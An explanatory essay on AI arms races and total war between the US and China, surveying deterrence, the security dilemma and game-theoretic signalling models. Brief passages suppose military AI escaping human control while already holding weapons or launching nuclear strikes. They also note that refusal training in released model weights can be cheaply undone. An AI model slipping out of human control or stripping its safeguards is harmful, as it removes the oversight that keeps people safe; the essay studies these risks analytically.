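# Preparing for Total War with Advanced AI: Signals of Attack, Arms Races and Catastrophic Risk

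## The argument against preparing for total war with AI, and the case for it

In a total war, a state commits its whole economy and society to defeating the enemy completely. The two World Wars are the usual examples, and historians often add the Napoleonic Wars. Limited war, in which a state fights with part of its resources for a restricted political aim, is far more common. Since 2024, strategists, AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies have argued over which kind of war the United States should plan for as it builds military AI, with China as the expected opponent.

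Much of the argument concerns AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely. One camp wants the United States to develop both first and to hold forces that could win an all-out war, because it thinks such forces will deter rivals from attacking. The other camp thinks they will make rivals expect to be attacked.

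The case for preparing rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. The case against rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The same purchase of missiles can both deter an attack and prompt such a response. AEI's *Our Prewar Era* quotes a 2023 remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, that shows how one state's preparations look to another. He said he could not say what China intended, but that it was preparing for a war, and specifically for a war with the United States. According to CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996 had already done much to spur China's effort to offset the American military advantage, and the Kosovo conflict of 1999 did the same for Russia's.

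### Where the idea of total war comes from

Writers often trace total war to Carl von Clausewitz's phrase "absolute war", though the link is weaker than it sounds. Clausewitz was a Prussian general whose unfinished *On War* appeared after his death in 1831. Bassford, in *Clausewitz's Categories of War*, counts only six uses of the phrase in the book. Five are in Book 8, which Clausewitz never fully revised, and none are in Book 1, which he revised carefully. The phrase's meaning also shifts, since Clausewitz says in one place that Napoleon achieved absolute war and a couple of pages later that nobody ever has. Bassford concludes that Clausewitz tried out the idea and then abandoned it.

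Clausewitz replaced it with a thought experiment in which war is nothing but a collision of forces, where each side's effort compels the other to match it and the effort climbs to the extreme. As Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* explains, he called this a "logical fantasy" because real wars involve real organisations, with all their variety and unpredictability, interacting over time. *On War* (Ye, 2024), a student paper that applies Clausewitz to superintelligence, identifies three constraints that Clausewitz thought kept real war short of the extreme. In his view, war never breaks out wholly unexpectedly. It is never a single short blow, because no state can bring all its forces to bear at once. Its result is also never final, so neither side has reason to stake everything on it. These constraints become important again when AI is involved.

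The term "total war" came later. French politicians coined it in the crisis of 1916 and 1917, according to Segesser (2014), in *Controversy*, and General Erich Ludendorff, who had run much of Germany's war effort, popularized it with his 1935 book *Der totale Krieg*. Historians have a low opinion of the book and tend to attribute its influence mostly to its title. A newspaper report of the time, *The Complete War*, describes the book's programme for a nation in which trade, industry, food, finance and propaganda come under the same iron discipline as the army, and in which declaring war is a waste of time. Ludendorff wanted politics to serve war, and said openly that Clausewitz's theories, which made war a tool of politics, had to be discarded. As Bassford points out, he also assumed that total victory and total defeat were the only possible outcomes, even for states with modest political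 aims.

Segesser considers a truly total war impossible and divides the notion into total aims, total methods, total mobilisation and total control, which historians can look for separately. "Total" is therefore a matter of degree, and a country can go far on one element without showing another at all. Limited war is just as hard to define. It became a worked-out doctrine in the nuclear age, when, according to *Limited War*, fear of nuclear war convinced planners that they had to create limits deliberately because they could not count on them to arise by themselves. Bassford recalls three US Army colonels who opened a briefing on Iraq, not long after the 2003 invasion, by describing American objectives there as quite limited. The United States had just destroyed Iraq's army and government and meant to remake its politics. It had used only a small part of its own resources, which is presumably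 what the colonels had in mind, but the war was hardly limited for the Iraqi state. A government can decide how much it will commit to a war, but it cannot decide that for its enemy.

### What optimising for total war would involve

Optimising for total war means choosing forces, industry and AI systems by how well they would serve in an all-out war rather than in smaller, more likely conflicts. This would change what a country buys.

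A limited war favors small numbers of precise weapons and commanders who can stop when told to. An all-out war uses up equipment for years, so it favors autonomous drones, vessels and ground vehicles that are cheap enough to lose by the hundred thousand. It also favors factories that can replace them, with spare capacity, stockpiled parts and civilian plants that can switch to making weapons. AI that can plan entire campaigns is valuable too, including which power stations, ports and troop concentrations to hit, in what order, and how to supply the attacking forces. So is automated command, because an enemy seeking complete victory will try to kill the commanders and cut their links to the troops. An automated force could keep fighting without them, but it might also keep fighting after the war should have ended.

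### The decisive lead, and the answer to it

The critics were responding most directly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. His position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. He expects AGI to bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes that line with open scepticism. Aschenbrenner argues that an alliance of democracies should use a healthy lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, much as American power backed the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

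Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. In an October 2024 essay, which Ye quotes, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a US-led coalition gains a clear advantage in powerful AI and with it "robust military superiority". A few months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he argued that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be alone in having the most powerful models. Since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.

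Other critics replied to both men at greater length in early 2025. They made four main claims about total war.

1. Most wars are limited, and political will and the resources a state is ready to commit decide them more than technology does.
2. A state that optimises for total war necessarily signals that it means to attack, and the signal can help to bring the war about.
3. Total war drives the combatants to invent, adapt and fight in unorthodox ways that nobody can predict.
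4. AI capabilities broad enough to meet all those eventualities increase the danger from autonomous AI, that is, from systems that act outside human control.

The evidence for claim 1 comes mostly from the war in Afghanistan. The US economy is nearly 1,200 times the size of the Afghan one, and US weapons were better in every category. Yet the United States left in 2021 after spending some $2.3 trillion, and the Taliban retook the country. The United States would probably have won a total war, perhaps for less money, but it never cared enough about the outcome to wage one. The Cold War is a looser example. Neither superpower gained a military edge that changed the basic balance. The widening economic gap helped the United States more, because it could keep paying for allies and arms when the Soviet Union could not. The critics suggest that if AI makes America richer, the country will get much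 of the military benefit anyway, because wars will cost it relatively less.

This is persuasive about wars like Afghanistan, but less so about a war over Taiwan, where both governments might care a great deal about the outcome. Claim 1 also has a gap that more examples would not fill. Even if total war is rare, it could be worth preparing for because it would do so much damage, just as people insure their houses although most never burn down. The critics accept that technology would be critical in a total war, so they need to show that preparing for one makes it more likely, or worse, which they argue in the other three claims.

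The argument depends mostly on claim 2, where "necessarily" is probably too strong. Finland prepares its entire society for war, but this would be hard to mistake for a plan to conquer Russia. Kendall's remark supports the weaker claim that a large build-up leads a rival to plan for war even when the rival is unsure what the build-up is for. How much weaker this claim is depends on what the rival sees and on whether a state with peaceful intentions would have bought the same things. Game theorists have turned the second condition into formal models of signalling.

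The critics' clearest case for claim 4 is nuclear command. In an all-out war, a state would fear losing contact with its own forces, and would have a strong incentive to let AI plan and even launch nuclear strikes without waiting for orders. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. The critics think the situations that would call for such a capability are too unlikely to justify giving it to an AI. They also worry that these preparations would leave behind AI systems in charge of weapons, supply and command. If one of these slipped out of control, it would already have weapons, which an AI that slipped out of control in a laboratory would have to find.

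The two sides disagree about whether readiness for total war raises or lowers *p*, the probability of a catastrophe in any one year. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured, the chance over a century is about 63%. If readiness doubled *p*, that chance would rise to about 87%, and if readiness halved *p*, it would fall to about 39%.

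The critics do not ask the United States to give up on superintelligence, which they regard as infeasible, and they think that staying economically competitive may matter. They make three recommendations:

- leave out capabilities that most conflicts do not require and that greatly add to the risk from autonomous AI;
- favour defensive capabilities, above all those that show defensive intentions;
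- size the military advantage to actual US interests in the world instead of hypothetical extremes.

The first is narrower than it looks, since a capability has to fail both tests before anyone drops it. The second assumes that people can tell defensive AI from offensive AI, which is doubtful for a planning system that could as easily plan an invasion. The third leaves open whether Taiwan counts as an actual interest or as a step toward the hypothetical extreme, and most of the practical disagreement is about Taiwan. The critics also advise keeping a wide manufacturing base so that the country can adapt to a conflict of any size. Advocates of total-war readiness want nearly the same thing, so the two camps disagree less about manufacturing than about AI.

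### If superintelligence makes attack cheap

The best objection to claim 1 came up in the online debate that followed. Political will matters in war because war is expensive and kills people. Suppose one side's lead in AI were equal to centuries of ordinary technological progress. That side might shut down every rival AI project remotely, or knock an enemy's officials unconscious, disable its weapons and cut off its power, all within moments and with almost no losses or expense. A government would need very little political will to fight a war like that. The objector did not think this certain, or even likely, but could not see how to plan for it without also trying to be first.

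The critics' side conceded that the distinction between limited and total war collapses if AGI turns into superintelligence very fast, the armed forces adopt it very fast, and each further increment of attacking power costs very little. Building AI for attack might then even make sense, since only strong norms against using it could prevent war. But they doubted the third condition, at least for the first couple of years. Even if superintelligent systems were by then running constant cyber operations, conducting the air war and doing the military planning, crippling a country like China would still be enormously expensive, because somebody would have to build the drones or the superweapon and secure every data centre. The objector replied that an early superintelligence might find it easy to design microscopic self-replicating machines, which would do their own manufacturing. Neither side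 claimed to know the odds.

Ye's paper uses Clausewitz to reach the same conclusion. Superhuman AI could remove all three of his limits on war: an attack could come almost instantly, new weapons could make it a single blow, and the winner's technological superiority could make the result permanent. If that is right, the "logical fantasy" of 1832 becomes a plausible forecast. Ye also allows that the race may be partly imaginary, since American politicians may have overestimated how badly China wants AGI, and their talk of cutting ties could be a cause of the race rather than a response to it.

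There are reasons to think the restraints on total war will hold for some time. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would bring military advantages, but that people easily overstate them and expect too much from being first. Enemies adapt in ways that would deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence, and AGI on the battlefield would run into many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers hard. The critics of 2025 had a related doubt about Amodei's idea of a lasting lead. They thought it would last only if there were a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence, and the rival could not cross it. Otherwise, the rival would be heavily armed and only somewhat behind.

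That leaves a period in which nobody knows who is ahead or by how much. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether this period before AGI holds the greatest risks. A state can frighten its rival without having a decisive lead if the rival believes that one is coming.

### The case for readiness

Mara Karlin, a US assistant secretary of defense from 2021 to 2023, reads recent history the opposite way. In "The Return of Total War", the opening essay of Foreign Affairs' *World of War* (2024), she declares the era of limited war over. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the largest land war in Europe since 1945. More than 50 countries have coordinated military supplies for Ukraine, while China, Iran and North Korea have helped Russia. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 grew into a regional conflict involving several states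 and armed groups. In both wars she sees combatants drawing on vast resources, mobilising their societies, hitting a broad range of targets and reshaping their economies, which is close to what earlier theorists called total war.

Her definition is looser than the usual one because it does not require either side to seek the other's complete defeat. A war can be comprehensive in her sense and still be limited for most of the states involved, so some of her disagreement with the critics is about terminology. But her main point does not depend on the definition. If today's wars last for years and depend on production, a military that has prepared for short, distant wars is poorly prepared for the ones it is likely to fight.

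The deterrent argument is that a government tempted to attack weighs whether it can win and what it would lose. If its opponent has munitions for only a few weeks and cannot make more, the attacker can plan to outlast it. If the opponent is ready only for a small war, the attacker can threaten a bigger one. Readiness for a long, wide war removes both options, so the war does not start. Karlin therefore ends her essay by urging Washington to prepare for total war as the best way to avoid one.

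Others argue that a limited war might not stay limited. Mearsheimer (2024), in *War and International Politics*, finds that modern wars tend strongly to escalate beyond the control of political leaders, whatever those leaders wanted at the start. He also insists that in the nuclear age a great-power war must never become total, so both sides of the debate can cite him. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) points out that America's rivals sell each other everything from munitions to drones and are in effect building a common arms industry, which raises the chance that a war in one region spreads to another. On this view, the critics are right that most wars in the past few decades have been limited, but that may not last. Clausewitz would have been wary of predicting either outcome. He thought it no more likely that war would always be monumental than that it would shrink again.

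Karlin distinguishes three ways to deter an attack. Denial makes it hard for the attacker to get what he wants. When Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, so Israel could wait almost a week and respond mildly. The defence may have cost ten times as much as the attack. Punishment threatens severe consequences. In October 2022, when President Biden and his advisers feared an even chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, American leaders warned their Russian counterparts of "catastrophic" results. Karlin thinks those warnings worked, along with pressure from China and India. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack and carry on. For instance, the US could spread its forces over more bases in the Pacific so that no single strike can disable them.

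It is hard to know how far these cases support her conclusion. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in October 2022, but we cannot know whether the warnings were the reason. A bigger problem is that the cases show air defences, phone calls and careful diplomacy at work in a crisis, and none of them tests whether a country organised for total war would have been safer. One of her examples even counts against her conclusion. Soon after the invasion, the Biden administration took the security dilemma seriously enough to postpone a routine test of an intercontinental missile, for fear that Vladimir Putin would misread it.

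She acknowledges that closer cooperation among America's partners could accidentally cause escalation by making a competitor feel less secure, and that partners who feel protected by American power may take foolish risks. She still judges that the benefits outweigh these dangers. She also notes that a military surge deters adversaries less over time, as they get used to it and plan around it.

Brookings' *Prevailing in an era of comprehensive conflict* (2025), her testimony to a congressional committee, recommends investing in nuclear modernisation, undersea vessels, uncrewed systems, cyber capabilities, AI, munitions and the submarine-building industry. This covers a good part of what optimising for total war would involve, but it does not include handing command to machines or chasing a decisive lead in superintelligence. She also gives a reason to doubt that such a lead would last. Borrowing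 from the military writer J. F. C. Fuller, she says that every improvement in weapons eventually meets a counter-improvement that makes it obsolete. In 2022 experts hailed Ukraine's precision-guided munitions as a game-changer, but by late 2023 Russian jamming had made some of them much less effective. This raises a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's argument and gives some support to claim 3, although she draws the opposite conclusion about readiness.

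A middle position combines Karlin's diagnosis with the critics' second recommendation. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* agrees that total war is back, and cites Chinese, Russian and Iranian cyber operations against water, power and telecommunications systems. It proposes a defensive response in which the whole of society prepares to withstand an attack, as in Finland, Sweden and Poland. This should frighten a rival less than a fleet of autonomous bombers would. It may not reassure the rival entirely, since a country that can survive a counter-attack risks less by striking first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were worried enough about this to sign a treaty limiting their defences against each other's missiles.

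## When a military build-up looks like a plan to attack

The critics' second claim was that a state that optimises for total war necessarily signals that it means to attack. A choice tells a rival about a government's aims only if a government with other aims would have chosen differently. So the claim depends on how many governments that didn't want to attack anyone would have bought the same forces.

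### Jervis's four worlds

Most later work on this question starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) borrows Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but each will run after a rabbit if he thinks another is about to. Two states deciding whether to arm can be in the same position. Each likes it best when neither arms and least when only the other does, so each will arm if it is frightened enough of being caught unarmed. That fear depends on what it would lose. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on all sides.

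Jervis thought two variables determine how much one state's arming endangers another. One is the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. He measured this partly by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents. If one side adds $100 million, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the replies keep shrinking, so the two spend $200 million in total. If it takes $1.50, the replies are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and they keep growing until one side runs out of money.

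*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models war as a game that switches from having only peaceful equilibria to having only warlike ones as the advantage moves from extreme defence to extreme offence. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Even while peace lasts in the model, each shift towards offence leaves states worse off.

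The other variable is distinguishability, or whether an observer can tell forces built for defence from forces built for attack. If the difference is visible, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. Jervis thought this nearly abolished the security dilemma, whereas an advantage for the defence only makes it less severe. Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

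| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell attacking forces from defending ones | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and attacking may be the best protection | A milder dilemma: states of similar size can all be fairly safe |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; attackers give warning as they arm | Doubly safe |

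Jervis placed most of history in the top right. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, though mainly because governments misjudged the technology. He thought Europe would have been in the bottom right if they had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. His nuclear example of the bottom right was a world in which both superpowers relied on undetectable missile submarines and neither took limited nuclear war seriously. One side's submarine missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines, so neither side needs to match the other's numbers. Land-based missiles, by contrast, can destroy each other, so each side worries when the other adds more.

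"Necessarily" could only be right in the bottom row of the table, because in the top row peaceful states and aggressors buy the same arms. Even in the bottom row, Jervis allowed for peaceful states that want offensive arms. The offence may be so strong that defending is too expensive, a state may expect to have to retake ground it loses early in a war, or it may have committed to attack its rival if the rival attacks somebody else. The last case is close to the American position over Taiwan. Ships and aircraft that could break a blockade of the island could also threaten the mainland.

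The quantity of weapons can be evidence of a plan to attack even when their type is ambiguous. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. Forces built for total war raise this question more than most, because they exceed what more likely wars require. But Jervis warned that governments often get the answer wrong. A state with far more weapons than it seems to need may just be very frightened, and if others treat it as an aggressor, it will buy more.

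### How much a rival should learn

Bayes' rule shows how far a build-up ought to change a rival's mind. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is expansionist, and expects an expansionist neighbour to build up with probability 0.9. Let *q* be the probability that a peaceful neighbour would build up too. After seeing a build-up, the rival should believe that the neighbour is expansionist with probability

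(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *q*).

If *q* is 0.6, this comes to 0.18/0.66, or about 0.27. If *q* is 0.1, it comes to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The weapons and the initial suspicion are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because peaceful states are less likely to build in the second. If peaceful states were as likely to build as expansionist ones, the figure would stay at 0.2 and the rival would have learned nothing.

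A decision not to build up is also evidence about a state's intentions, and sometimes stronger evidence than a build-up. When *q* is 0.6, seeing a neighbour not build lowers the rival's suspicion from 20% to about 6%, a larger change than the rise a build-up would have caused.

If everyone knows that frightened states arm, rational governments should discount ambiguous arming and carry on as before, which would prevent a spiral. This is why "necessarily" is too strong. A spiral can still start because a government has to know *q* to apply the discount, and the two sides are likely to estimate it differently. The builder knows its own motives and assumes that anyone in its position would have built. The rival tends to forget how threatening it looks itself, a mistake that Jervis thought common, and so sees no innocent reason for the build-up. It may put the probability that the builder plans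 to attack at 0.69 when 0.27 was warranted.

The calculation also covers only intentions. If the build-up doubles the damage an attack would do, the expected damage (probability times size) rises to about 2.7 times what it was, even with *q* at 0.6, where suspicion barely changes. And a government that trusts its neighbour's present leaders still has to consider their successors, who will inherit the weapons.

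### Fear without bias

Writers used to explain the spiral mostly by psychology, arguing that leaders misread one another and so grow more and more suspicious. The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked whether it could also happen among rational governments. In his model, from *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997), each of two states is either greedy or merely seeking security, and neither knows which the other is. Each also has its own intelligence reports, which are right more often than not, so neither knows how suspicious the other is. The states choose whether to build arms and whether to attack, and then get one more chance to attack. Kydd assumes some advantage in striking first, since without it two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

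In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, a security seeker builds up its military if it fears its rival but not if it trusts it. A state that sees a build-up can therefore rule out a trusting security seeker, which leaves greedy states and fearful security seekers. Its suspicion should rise, even though nobody has made a mistake. It allows for the possibility that fear motivated the build-up, but this only partly offsets its suspicion, because some peaceful states would have held back.

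Kydd also found that weak states, and states that arms races and wars would hurt badly, are especially likely to hold back as a signal. The United States and China are not weak, and both can pay for an arms race, though a war would do them great harm. The gesture has to carry a moderate risk, because even a greedy state would give up something of no military value, and no government would dare to give up too much.

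Kydd also modelled the hawks' view in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, where arms races result from a real conflict of interest combined with doubt about whether one side can bear the strain of more military spending. In that model, arms control is hard to achieve just when states need it most. Both models are internally consistent, so we cannot tell from the mathematics which one describes the United States and China. That depends on whether their quarrel over Taiwan comes mostly from fear or from incompatible aims.

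### Spending money, tying hands and changing the odds

A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to copy it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A government can sink costs by paying up front for something that doesn't affect whether it later prefers fighting to backing down, or it can tie its hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. In his model, leaders do not bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. Tying hands gets them better results on average but carries a higher risk of war, since a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up fighting if the other side stands firm.

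Weapons programmes look like sunk costs, and Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, once cited such spending as proof of resolve. He was answering the charge that his preference for conventional forces undercut the nuclear deterrent. He said the United States had just spent $2 billion strengthening that deterrent, and that it was absurd to think the country would have unbalanced its budget for a weapon it never meant to use. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, is sceptical of spending alone as a signal, because some countries may be too rich for it to show their resolve. Spending on AI should be similarly uninformative in a country whose companies would build most of the AI anyway.

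Slantchev's bigger objection is that military preparations are rarely just an expense, because they also change each side's chance of winning. Suppose a government values a disputed island at 100, expects a war to cost it 40, and would win with probability 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40, or −10, so it would rather back down and get nothing. If it mobilises until its chance of winning is 0.6, fighting is worth 20. The money spent on mobilising is gone whether or not it fights, so the government now prefers war to backing down.

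In Slantchev's full model, only one side knows how much it values the prize, and both choose how far to mobilise before deciding whether to attack. Governments that care little about the prize do not mobilise, and those that care a great deal mobilise so heavily that the opponent gives way, so neither case leads to war. Those in between attack, because they mobilise enough to want to fight but not enough to make the opponent yield. Uncertainty led both sides to arm, but by this point neither is uncertain about anything, and once armed, each finds war the best choice left. Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War. The published version of the model, *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005), also finds that bluffing can happen in equilibrium, contrary to Fearon.

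This gives some support to advocates of readiness. Slantchev begins with a remark by Count Witte, the Russian statesman, that prudent preparation and wise policy together guarantee against war for any but the gravest reasons. But the model does not show that a bigger force is always safer, and a country passes through the dangerous range before its force becomes overwhelming. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, it may never be able to build an overwhelming force. The model also deals with a crisis, in which the opponent can respond only with its own mobilisation. In a peacetime build-up, the opponent has years to try to match each step.

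### An arms race in which nobody learns anything

So far the trouble has come from what a rival infers. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström show that an arms race can start without any inference. In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each government's payoffs are as follows.

| | The rival builds | The rival does not build |
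|---|---|---|
| It builds | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| It does not build | −*d* | 0 |

Here *d* is the harm of facing the new weapon without having one, *μ* is the gain from being the only one with it, and *c* is the cost of building it, which may be political or moral as well as financial. Each government knows its own *c* but not its rival's. The two costs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Even the highest possible cost is below *d*, so a government will build if it is sure its rival will. A government whose *c* is below *μ* builds regardless of what its rival does. This is the committed aggressor of the story, and such governments are rare if *μ* is small.

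Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of governments are committed aggressors. A government that faces a 5% chance of meeting one will build if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, and 11% of governments have costs that low. The chance that a rival builds is then 11%, so governments with costs up to about 1.46 will build, which is 18% of them. As governments continue this reasoning, the share that will build rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%, all before any of them has bought anything.

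In general, an arms race is certain, however few aggressors there are, if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with costs no higher than *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. An even spread of costs always satisfies it, but it fails when too few governments have low costs. If *F*(*c*) in the example were (*c*/8)², the chain of fear could stop with fewer than 0.3% of governments building, although an arms race would still be possible if everyone expected one.

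When the condition holds, everyone builds, so *q* is 1 and a build-up reveals nothing about whether the builder plans to attack. A rival that thought its neighbour 5% likely to be an aggressor still thinks so afterwards. Claim 2 combines the idea that a build-up contributes to a ruinous race with the idea that it signals an attack. The first can be true without the second, so the critics could be right only about the race.

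The model requires mutual distrust. If either government's cost of arming becomes public, the chain never starts. Governments must also differ from one another by small degrees. With only a few distinct types, as in Kydd's model, a small enough share of greedy states would leave the others with no reason to arm. The model also covers only arming. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that supporters of deterrence might say an arms race prevents war by making it too costly, and they leave that question open.

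In an equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, non-binding announcements reduce the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero, provided aggressors are rare enough. Each government first says whether it is a hawk or a dove. Fairly tough governments say "hawk" because they most want to know what the other will do, even though every government wants its rival not to build and so has a reason to say "dove". If both say "hawk", each has shown that it is not a committed aggressor, and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", they mostly refrain, but a few of the doves are aggressors in disguise, and the occasional government they deceive suffers badly. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a treaty in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of the British one.

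None of this helps if striking first brings a large advantage, since even a government that expected its rival to stay peaceful would then be tempted to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a similar condition matters in another model. One side's toughness makes the other tougher when conflict would do them little harm and the first mover gains a lot. Otherwise it makes the other side more cautious, as supporters of deterrence expect. Both conditions for escalation hold in the scenario raised against the critics in the debate, where superintelligence lets a country attack with almost no losses.

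### Whether military AI can look defensive

If observers could recognise defensive AI, a state could prepare for a very large war without frightening its rivals so much. They are unlikely to be able to do this for software on its own. At an interwar disarmament conference, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that many cases are still clear even if the line is blurred. He was thinking of things like forts and heavy tanks. But a program that schedules supplies or finds vehicles in satellite images is as useful for invading as for resisting an invasion, and nobody can count copies of it from orbit.

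Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) treats this as a problem of information. The harder it is to tell a military technology from its civilian counterpart, the more closely states must monitor each other to detect cheating. The paper adds a second factor, integration, which is how closely the technology is tied to the rest of the armed forces and the civilian economy. A War on the Rocks article gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building that may hold unrelated trade secrets. An inspector with enough access to find out what the fermenter makes would also see the secrets. The article places computing for the most advanced AI in an awkward middle position. A training cluster of thousands of advanced chips is at least a physical thing, but the chips do not show what the model is for.

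Owners can also repurpose models quickly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A state that showed inspectors a peaceful model would therefore have to keep showing that the model had not been altered. Observers may also fail to distinguish companies from governments. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

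*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes between doubt about what a rival wants, imperfect observation of what it does, and doubt about what it believes. AI probably makes all three worse. A government may not know whether a rival's data centres are running military work, and even if its own are not, it cannot be sure the rival knows that.

Hardware gives more evidence of whether a build-up is meant for attack or defense. Jervis counted a weapon as purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's territory. A committee of military experts in the interwar talks used a cruder test, whether the weapon could move under its own power. Some AI-equipped systems look reasonably defensive by these tests.

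Short-range interceptors, the missiles and small drones that shoot down incoming ones, can only reach nearby targets, whatever software steers them. A battery fixed around a power station is hard to use for conquest, but one mounted on trucks can travel with an invading army. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without air defences covering the battlefield. Interceptors around a capital raise the worry behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences, that a country shielded from retaliation might strike first. But a rival might accept the same equipment around missile silos, where it protects only the ability to retaliate.

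Jervis classed warning systems as clearly defensive, and a fixed coastal radar is one of the best examples. The AI that interprets its images could quickly be reused in an attack drone, but a rival would then worry about the drone rather than the radar. Seabed sensors are harder to classify. They protect a harbour when placed near it, but if they were spread across an ocean and paired with AI good enough to sort through the noise, they might track the missile submarines that a state relies on as its second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

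Cyber defence easily passes the territorial test, because repairing its own software does not give a state access to an enemy's network. But rivals can see very little of this work, and it involves the same search for flaws as preparing an attack. A state could signal that its purpose is defensive by publishing the flaws it finds so that everyone can fix them. This is close to the middling sacrifice required in Kydd's model. A government planning an attack would be very reluctant to give up its best ways into enemy networks, though it could still keep a few flaws secret.

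Campaign-planning AI and automated command do badly on every test. They have no range and no fixed location, and a state could have a formidable defence without them. This gives some support to the critics' first recommendation, even if AI never escapes human control. But no single system shows whether a state plans to attack. Hitler also built forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once they had closed off Germany to the French, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. Interceptors and radars reassure a rival when they make up most of a state's forces, but they may look like cover for a large strike force if the state has one.

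### Paying to be believed

If others cannot judge a state's intentions from its weapons, the state might try to show them in other ways. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner described four in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tying hands would include public commitments to test AI models. Sunk costs would include licensing rules and expensive test facilities. Installment costs, which fall due later whatever the state does, would include continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs, which a state incurs now and may recover later, would include investment in interpretable models. They also warned that companies lead much of the work and may send messages that conflict with their government's, and that the openness a signal requires can compromise security.

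Several of these measures would show that a state is careful rather than peaceful, because a government preparing an attack also wants properly tested weapons that it can understand. In the Bayesian example, the hostile state is about as willing as the peaceful one to pay for the test facility, so a rival should learn little from it. Chip accounting looks like a better signal of peaceful intent if outsiders can check it, because it would expose a secret military programme.

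Patell and Guest examine the hardest case, in which a rival fears that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage that it could use to threaten other countries' survival. They think sunk costs fail altogether as signals in this case. The signal is meant to persuade the rival not to attack while the United States is still developing the advantage. An aggressive United States would want that even more than a restrained one, because it would gain more from having the advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

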